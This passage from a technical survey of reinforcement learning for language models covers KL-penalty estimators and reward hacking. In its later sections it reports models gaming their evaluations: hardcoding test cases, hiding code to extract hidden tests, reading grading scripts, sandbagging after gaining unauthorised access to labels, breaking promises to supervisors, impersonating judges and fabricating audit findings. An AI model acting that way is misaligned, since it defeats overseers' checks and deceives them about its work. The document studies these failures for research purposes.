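For $k_3$, both terms are needed, and they add up to 0.275. GRPO uses only the loss term, which Tang and Munos showed is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the divergence with its arguments reversed. The two divergences have nearly the same gradient when the policies are close (0.250 and 0.275 here), but they restrain a policy that has moved far away quite differently. The correct gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by $-\log \delta$, while $k_3$ in the loss multiplies it by $1 - \delta$. These factors are 4.6 and 0.99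 for a text that the policy makes 100 times as probable as the reference does, and −4.6 and −99 for a text it makes 100 times less probable. $k_3$ in the loss is therefore weak against texts the policy overproduces, and can cause very large updates when the policy samples a text it has made much less probable than the reference does.

The opposite order also changes the best policy, which Tang and Munos give as $\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) / (\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier three-response example at β = 1, C, the rare response with the highest reward, makes up 15% of the policy's output under the intended penalty and 66% under the opposite one, so the choice of estimator matters a great deal if C's reward is an error.

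Using $k_3$ in the reward can even give a gradient that points the wrong way. Suppose the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference's are both 0.5. The exact gradient is 0.198, which moves the policy back towards the reference. With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient is −0.202, which moves the policy further away. Because $k_3$ is never negative, it penalises the second option (by 2.39) for being too rare, which makes it rarer still. $k_1$ is negative for that option, so it gives a bonus instead.

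### From one token to a whole text

Language-model software usually estimates the penalty token by token. The log-ratio of token $t$ is $\ell_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$. These log-ratios sum to $k_1$ for the whole text by the product rule for probabilities. The per-token values of $k_3$ also sum to an unbiased estimate of the whole text's divergence, although this sum is not the same as $k_3$ computed from the whole text's ratio.

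The gradients do not carry over so easily. The exact gradient for a whole text is

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \sum_{u=t}^{T} \ell_u \Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

In the gradient of the sequence-level KL, each token's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is weighted by the sum of its own log-ratio $\ell_t$ and those of all later tokens, because the token affects which contexts the policy reaches. Earlier log-ratios drop out because the token cannot change them. A loss that sums $k_2$ over tokens has the gradient $\sum_t \ell_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, which omits the later log-ratios from each token's weight.

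Suppose the policy and the reference model both assign probability 0.5 to each of two first tokens, "a" and "b". Their distributions are identical after "a", but after "b" they differ as in the two-option example, with a divergence of 0.144. Generating "b" less often would reduce the total divergence, and the exact gradient for the logit of "b" (the parameter that sets its probability) is $0.25 \times 0.144 = 0.036$. The per-token loss gives a gradient of 0 for this logit, because the first token's distribution already matches the reference.

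The equivalence between $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss holds for a single token. It also holds for a whole text if the software sums the log-ratios before squaring, but not if it sums per-token squares. Liu and colleagues' proof meets this condition by treating the response as one action. $k_1$ in the reward stays correct for whole texts as long as each token's update includes the later log-ratios. Adding the per-token $k_3$ values to both the reward and the loss also works. Using per-token $k_3$ in the loss alone pulls each next-token distribution towards the reference, but it averages over contexts that the policy generated. Tang and Munos point out that the whole-text divergence in the opposite order would average over the reference's texts, so the per-token version does not correspond to it either.

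They tested the difference by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on its own samples to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the only objective. The divergence was large at the start. Using per-token $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only slightly, a correct per-token gradient reduced it steadily, and the whole-text gradient reduced it faster. Reducing the noise, either with a leave-one-out baseline or by dropping the earlier log-ratios, improved the results further.

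Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue that the per-token penalty is nevertheless the better choice for reasoning models, because the whole-text gradient penalises a token for all the divergence that follows it, over thousands of tokens. This is the credit-assignment problem with the penalty in place of the reward. As evidence, they compare average scores on seven question-answering datasets, which were 31.2% for GRPO and 10.6% for WARP, a method with a whole-text penalty. The comparison is weak because the two methods differ in more than the penalty. The argument is still reasonable, since the whole-text gradient is correct for the stated objective, but a developer may prefer a different objective that restrains each token separately.

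### *A Comedy of Estimators*

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025, revised 2026), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in training. They used RLOO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with five fresh responses per problem and at most 1,024 tokens per response. They tried $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

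| Setting | Average gradient for the whole text | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more robust but became unstable at β = 1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise, which grows with β, causes this instability. They attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to high bias and variance. The example above shows that this bias can push the policy in the wrong direction.

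Putting $k_3$ in the loss gave a biased gradient, but training was stable. The gradient is that of a slightly different but sensible penalty, which always pulls the next-token distribution towards the reference. So a biased gradient is dangerous when it amplifies drift or adds only noise, and fairly harmless when it still moves the policy back towards the reference.

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable settings on tasks close to the training data (MATH500 and MATH², a set of harder problems) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. The table gives the average relative improvement from using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss.

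| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so 19% would take a score of 40 to about 48. The correct gradient did better in both domains, but the domain where it helped most differed between the two models. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient. In a shorter experiment with Qwen at β = 0.1, this also beat using $k_3$ only in the loss. $k_1$ in the reward was best on mathematics, and $k_3$ in both places was best on science.

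The same β may not restrain the policy equally in both settings, which is a problem for this comparison. Scores fell as β rose, and in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty did best. A setting that restrained the policy less would therefore score higher even if its gradient were no better. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss, which fits this explanation, though $k_3$ in the loss also targets that divergence directly. Shah and colleagues say their measurements do not explain the gap in performance.

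### The correct gradient does not always score higher

Liu and colleagues compared KL estimators used in the loss. They trained with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems, using fresh samples and a strong penalty (β = 0.5). The table gives average benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-Math models, where general reasoning covers science and other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics, 7B | General reasoning, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | General reasoning, 1.5B |
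|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, $k_1$ in the loss behaved much like no penalty, although the larger model drifted further from the reference late in training. Compared with $k_3$, $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference and made training steadier, but scored slightly lower. The choice between them changed the score by about two points or less. Having an effective penalty lowered it by 7 to 30 points, so when a penalty is too strong, implementing it better lowers the score further.

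A fairer test compares the estimators' rewards at the same divergence from the reference. Tang and Munos did this for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH problems. $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against divergence at each β they tried. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy diverged the most for a given reward. They suggest that $k_3$ and the correct gradient gave similar results because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the order of the KL's arguments hardly matters. The results could differ with longer training, but they did not test this.

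### The weight missing from GRPO's penalty

All of these gradients assume that the current policy wrote the samples. When developers reuse a batch for several updates, an importance ratio corrects the reward part of GRPO's objective, but the $k_3$ penalty has no such weight. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, identified the omission and proposed the corrected penalty

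$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\, \rho_t\, k_3 \,\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's importance ratio, as in PPO.

In the two-option example, suppose the batch was sampled when the policy still matched the reference, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. The unweighted average of $k_3$ over these samples is 0.119. Weighting option 1 by 2 and option 2 by 2/3 gives the exact KL, 0.144.

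The weight also corrects the gradient, because it depends on $\theta$. Differentiating $\rho_t k_3$ produces both terms of the product rule, so the average gradient rises from 0.250 to the correct 0.275. The weight matters even with fresh samples, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because its derivative is not zero when its value is 1. Zhang and Ba recommend using two separate factors, one to correct for old samples and another, whose value is always 1, to supply the missing gradient.

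Liu and colleagues found the same omission in common implementations and proposed a different fix. They convert the loss into the equivalent reward term, then apply the importance ratio and PPO's clipping to it. When $k_1$ is in the reward, this correction is automatic because the ratio already multiplies a quantity that includes $k_1$.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with correctly weighted penalties. Their best result on AIME 2025 was 52.1%, compared with 40.6% for GRPO and 47.4% for DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. These runs don't isolate the effect of the weight, because the new method also used different clipping from GRPO and updated its reference model during training.

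A per-token weight corrects only the choice of the next token. The old policy also generated the preceding text, and correcting for that requires the probability ratio of the whole text, which is far too variable for long responses. Shah and colleagues therefore tested training on old samples empirically. They used asynchronous training, in which one set of processors keeps generating text while another updates the model, so samples come from a policy several updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the Countdown number puzzle with β = 0.005 at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (higher levels allow older samples).

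Training was unstable without a penalty, with $k_1$ in the loss, and with $k_3$ in the reward. It was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and $k_1$ in the reward again scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss on every evaluation task. None of the settings has an unbiased whole-text gradient in this situation, so an unbiased gradient can't explain the stability, which probably comes from a dependable pull towards a fixed model. The penalty could stabilise training here, whereas in the runs on fresh samples, leaving it out often gave the best scores.

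### Summing over the most probable tokens

Sampling is unavoidable for whole texts, but not for a single next token, where software can add up the exact divergence over the vocabulary. The obstacle is memory. With 150,000 vocabulary entries at two bytes each, a response of 32,768 tokens needs about 10 gigabytes for each model. Zhang and Ba reduce this by computing the sum exactly for only the $k$ most probable tokens, a set $q$, and sampling one token $z$ from the rest:

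$$\sum_{j \in q} \pi_\theta(j) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)} + m \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}$$

Here $m$ is the total probability of the tokens outside $q$, and the software treats the sampled part like a reward term. The value is unbiased, but the gradient again needs a correction, because differentiating the exact sum produces an extra term, the gradient of the total probability of $q$. This term would be zero if $q$ covered the whole vocabulary, since the total would always be 1, but it remains when $q$ covers only part of it. In the two-option example with only option 1 in $q$, the uncorrected gradient is 0.525, and subtracting the extra term of 0.25 gives 0.275. The corrected estimator is unbiased for any $k$.

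Zhang and Ba tested it on a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. Every variant in the table except GRPO used a reference that slowly follows the policy, and the top-k variants used $k = 32$.

| Penalty | Average accuracy on seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 34.8 |
| Top-k, usual order | 36.4 |
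| Top-k, usual order, plus a term that spreads probability | 42.5 |
| Top-k, opposite order | 42.3 |

In this task, the choice of penalty mattered more than estimating the usual one without bias. The correct gradient for the usual penalty gained only 1.6 points over $k_3$. Adding a term that moves probability away from the top tokens gained much more, even though this is the bias that the correction removes. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence helped almost as much and kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training. Dropping the sampled token from the swapped version makes it slightly biased, but this lowered the average by only 0.1 points.

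## What goes wrong when a sentence-level score is the target?

Policy-gradient training raises whatever score the developer supplies. If bad text can earn a high score, training makes that text more common. This is called reward hacking, and three faults in the score can cause it. A metric may measure the wrong quality. A learned score may be accurate on the texts that people rated but inaccurate on those the policy writes later. A program that checks answers may accept a response that doesn't do the task. Researchers often group all three under reward hacking, although each needs a different fix.

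### Better ROUGE, worse summaries

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles. They started with maximum likelihood and then used self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the output and the reference, even if other words come in between.

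They also asked people to judge the summaries of 100 of the articles. Five raters per summary saw the article, the human summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which. The raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
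|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the best ROUGE scores and the worst human ratings. The most common defect was a string of short, truncated sentences near the end. One summary of a Formula 1 race report trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also said that Jenson Button, who never started the race, had out-qualified a rival. The reference said this about Hamilton, so the words still matched. The summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the maximum-likelihood version.

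ROUGE-L doesn't require complete sentences, so a fragment can add matching words with little penalty. Switching the reward to ROUGE-2 did not help, as summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The last row of the table comes from minimising a weighted sum of the two losses, with 0.9984 on the reward loss and 0.0016 on the likelihood loss. The weights are so unequal partly because the losses have different scales. The mixed loss kept about two fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L and raised both human ratings above those for maximum likelihood. Like the KL penalty, the likelihood term keeps the policy near fluent text, but it uses human summaries instead of a reference model. Neither rating measured accuracy, and the mixed model's summary of the same race also contained a false statement about Button.

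*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a milder case in translation, using a similar mixture of losses with a sentence-level relative of BLEU as the reward. The reinforcement-learning stage raised BLEU for English to French by less than a point, and human raters scored the translations about the same as before. The gain may have been too small for raters to notice, so the result shows that BLEU can rise without ratings improving, but not that the translations got worse.

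### When the labellers are the metric

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on human choices instead of overlap metrics, and the models learned to copy. With 60,000 human labels and no supervised training on summaries, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It copied selectively, opening 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". The untrained model also skipped such openings, so this selectivity may not have come from the reward.

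Copying had an advantage. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

| Model | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

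The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy. These instructions did not mention copying, so copying was an easy way to satisfy them.

That does not explain why labellers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences even to the trained model, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, because checking for copied text is much faster than checking a paraphrase against the article. The researchers did not notice this during training, partly because collecting labels continuously made quality control harder. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with the labellers 46% of the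 time and with one another about 60% of the time.

The reward model probably worked as intended here, since it predicted what the labellers would choose. The labellers' choices were the faulty metric. Labellers from the same company also did the final evaluation, so it could not reveal the fault.

### Three ways a learned score goes wrong

A reward model can also fail when its labels are mostly right. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) identified three causes and demonstrated each with small models. In some experiments, they treated Sudoku as a text-generation task by writing out the 81 digits row by row. The model receives the first 36 to 80 digits and writes the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid, and a simple program can check whether the grid is actually valid.

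The classifier learned from a million grids, of which 500 (0.05%) were invalid but mislabelled "valid". All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 that it was given. An ordinary test set hides such an error because these grids are rare and have the same wrong label there.

Reinforcement learning soon made the rare pattern common, with about 85% of the policy's grids ending in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct continuations. The average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator trained by maximum likelihood on the same flawed data got 74.7% right, because it imitated the bad examples only as often as they occurred.

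A reward model can learn a spurious pattern even when its training labels are correct. For Chinese–English translation, Pang and colleagues trained a model on translations in which experts had marked the errors. The model predicted which words were free of errors, and its scores were used as rewards. In the data, 98.3% of ellipses ("...") lay outside the marked errors, so the model gave ellipses a reward close to 1. After training, more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained one. BLEU never exceeded 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 for maximum likelihood.

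In other runs the policy settled on different words, such as "conduct", so suppressing one word may only lead to overuse of another. About 95% of the occurrences of "conduct" were free of errors, and one policy wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. Better credit assignment would not have prevented the failure, because this reward already scored every token separately. It would only have steered the policy more precisely towards the words that the faulty score rewarded. The failure occurred even though a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 was in place throughout.

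**Covariate shift** occurs when the policy writes kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data. One experiment rewarded summaries that a classifier classified as faithful to a group of articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two or fewer. Such summaries are arguably faithful because they claim almost nothing, but nobody had labelled summaries like these as acceptable.

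A further Sudoku experiment measured the effect directly. When every training grid ended in 1, the classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits.

These demonstrations show that the failures can happen, but not how often, because Pang and colleagues built several of the datasets to contain the flaw and used generators far smaller than current language models. More varied labels also leave fewer gaps for a policy to exploit.

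### Length and flattery

A policy can easily change the length of its text, and the score determines whether the text gets longer or shorter. The faithfulness classifier drove summaries towards two tokens, while ROUGE-2 drove them to the maximum length. Without a KL penalty, Jaques and colleagues' chatbot also always wrote replies of the maximum length. Pang and colleagues describe how a policy could earn a high reward with long nonsense if annotators carelessly marked every long paragraph as good negotiation.

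Flattery can raise a model's score by winning people's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively agreeable. *Reinforcement Learning 101*, a newsletter article, reports that the model endorsed wrong answers, echoed users' positions and opened its replies with compliments. It attributes this to a training process that could not distinguish agreeable answers from helpful ones. This is plausible, but the incident alone doesn't show which part of the reward was responsible.

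If people prefer a flattering answer, a perfectly accurate reward model will reward flattery, and more labels from the same people will not help. If they dislike the amount of flattery the policy produces, the reward model has generalised badly, and new labels on the policy's outputs should correct it. The choice of raters matters in the first case. Pang and colleagues cite a finding that training on human feedback can amplify one-sided political views. The researchers who reported it attributed the effect to an unrepresentative group of annotators.

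### Hacked verifiers and judges

Verifiable rewards don't depend on human taste, but code can pass the tests without doing the task. Suppose a task asks for a function that squares a number, and the tests try only 2 and 3. A program that returns 4 for 2, 9 for 3 and 0 for everything else passes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases among the things current models routinely do to score well, along with training on the test set and playing down problems in their work.

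Some hacks target the checking process itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from recent models. In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training opened or searched for the grading script in up to a third of samples on some tasks. These cases show how the models behave when they can access a check, but not which training reward taught them that behaviour.

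When no exact check exists, developers often use another language model as a judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first, they scored each investigation on its own, either for how concerning its findings were or for whether it identified a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established.

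They then asked a judge to compare two investigations of the same target, which proved harder to exploit. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because an auditor that only investigates targets with something to find never loses reward for a false alarm. With nothing to find in half of each batch, the auditor, based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5, rarely raised false alarms and scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

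A model that judges itself is even easier to exploit. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a toy project, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scores from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers. The scoring reply was rewarded only for naming a valid number, so training did not directly encourage high scores. But training could still favour answers that received high scores, and in one of the 60 runs the model learned to state in its answer that the answer was complete and deserved full marks.

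If developers add a monitor that penalises the hacks it detects, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit its flaws too. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point to policies that learned hacks too subtle for a judge to notice and to others that impersonated the judge. Their alternative keeps the flagged samples in training but confines what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. In tests with small models and simple monitors, deleting these parameters also removed some hacks that the monitor had missed.

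### Telling the faults apart

| Fault | Example | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad metric | Copied summaries that labellers prefer | The original raters or formula still approve of the output on a second look | Change the metric, the instructions or the raters |
| Learned score outside its training data | Two-token summaries | Raters reject outputs that the reward model scores highly | Label the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model |
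| Flawed check | Hardcoded test cases | A stricter check rejects the response | Add tests, and keep the grader out of reach |

Real failures can combine these faults. The grids ending in 7 came from wrong labels, a fault in the metric, but the damage was large only because the policy moved to a region that the training data barely covered. A judge model is a learned score that developers use as a check, so it can fail in both ways.

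In theory, no repair to a proxy reward fully prevents hacking. Pang and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and colleagues that every non-trivial proxy is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The result covers all possible policies, so it does not imply that training will find such a change.

### Does training teach models to please the grader?

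A model could learn many separate tricks, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call this general strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and measures whether its behaviour follows. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the result is the gap

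$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}\, R(\text{grader for, users against}) - \mathrm{logit}\, R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

where $R$ is the share of solutions that use comprehensions and $\mathrm{logit}\, R = \log \frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The design rules out simpler explanations. The documents always describe a grader and users with conflicting preferences, because a model that read only about the grader's preference might infer that users wanted the same thing. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so there is no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

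They validated the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

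The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional EU law grew during the run. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed little, so later checkpoints were not simply better at absorbing the documents. The grader's advantage clearly increased on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

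A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

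In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so being told that the grader wanted results hardly changed its behaviour. The deception nearly stopped when it was told that the grader wanted honesty. A task about falsifying reports showed the same pattern.

Models that had learned to reward hack were also more sensitive to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

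This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced these models' behaviour, because the experiment changed those beliefs directly. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the increase is weaker, because it comes from successive checkpoints of one run. The effect may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

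Differences in training might explain such disagreements. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out rarer, when the environments are diverse enough.

Suppose a run has 10,000 updates. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in about 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, but in only about 10 if there are 1,000. Guessing what the grader checks may earn reward in all 10,000 updates in both cases, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. The framework could help to test arguments like this one.

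If the hypothesis holds, more varied training makes a narrow hack such as overusing "conduct" earn less reward, but strengthens the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues add that broader training may not remove this habit once a model has it, because a model that guesses correctly what the grader rewards also earns full reward in the new environments.

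## How does reward hacking grow with optimisation, and does the KL penalty stop it?

Measuring how reward hacking grows during training requires a trustworthy score for the policy's texts at every stage, and human ratings are too expensive to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, and optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The gold and proxy scores rose together at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which the researchers called overoptimisation.

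They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This selection also produces a new distribution over responses, whose divergence from the reference is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For the best of 1,000 responses, the divergence is 5.9 nats.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

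$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

The score is 0 for the starting policy, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The $\alpha$s and $\beta$s are constants fitted to the data, so $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ are unrelated to β, the weight of the KL penalty.

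Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$, so the gold score peaks at

$$d = \exp\left( \frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}}{\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}} - 1 \right)$$

with a value of $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d$. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - 2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d$, and the peak is at $d = \alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} / (2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}})$.

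Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.5$. The gold score peaks at $d = 2.72$, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls back to zero at about 55 nats. If a better reward model lowers $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats. The peak moves this far because its location depends exponentially on the ratio $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$. For best-of-n with $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}} = 0.25$, the gain would peak at 4 nats and return to zero at 16.

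Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the law then predicted the result of an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold near the start of training.

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and higher. A single value of $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fitted the reinforcement-learning runs at all proxy sizes, while $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More labels also helped, though the trend was less regular, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy, with six billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

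Divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, however. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same change in score, partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and PPO's peaked higher.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs. When they added one, the gold score at any given divergence did not measurably change. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so they compared its effect to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement, which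 may have reduced the explicit penalty's effect.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with GRPO. It used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores from 0 to 9. When these smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum from the judge used in training, and every policy showed severe reward hacking by the gold judge's standard. A larger judge delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the hacking.

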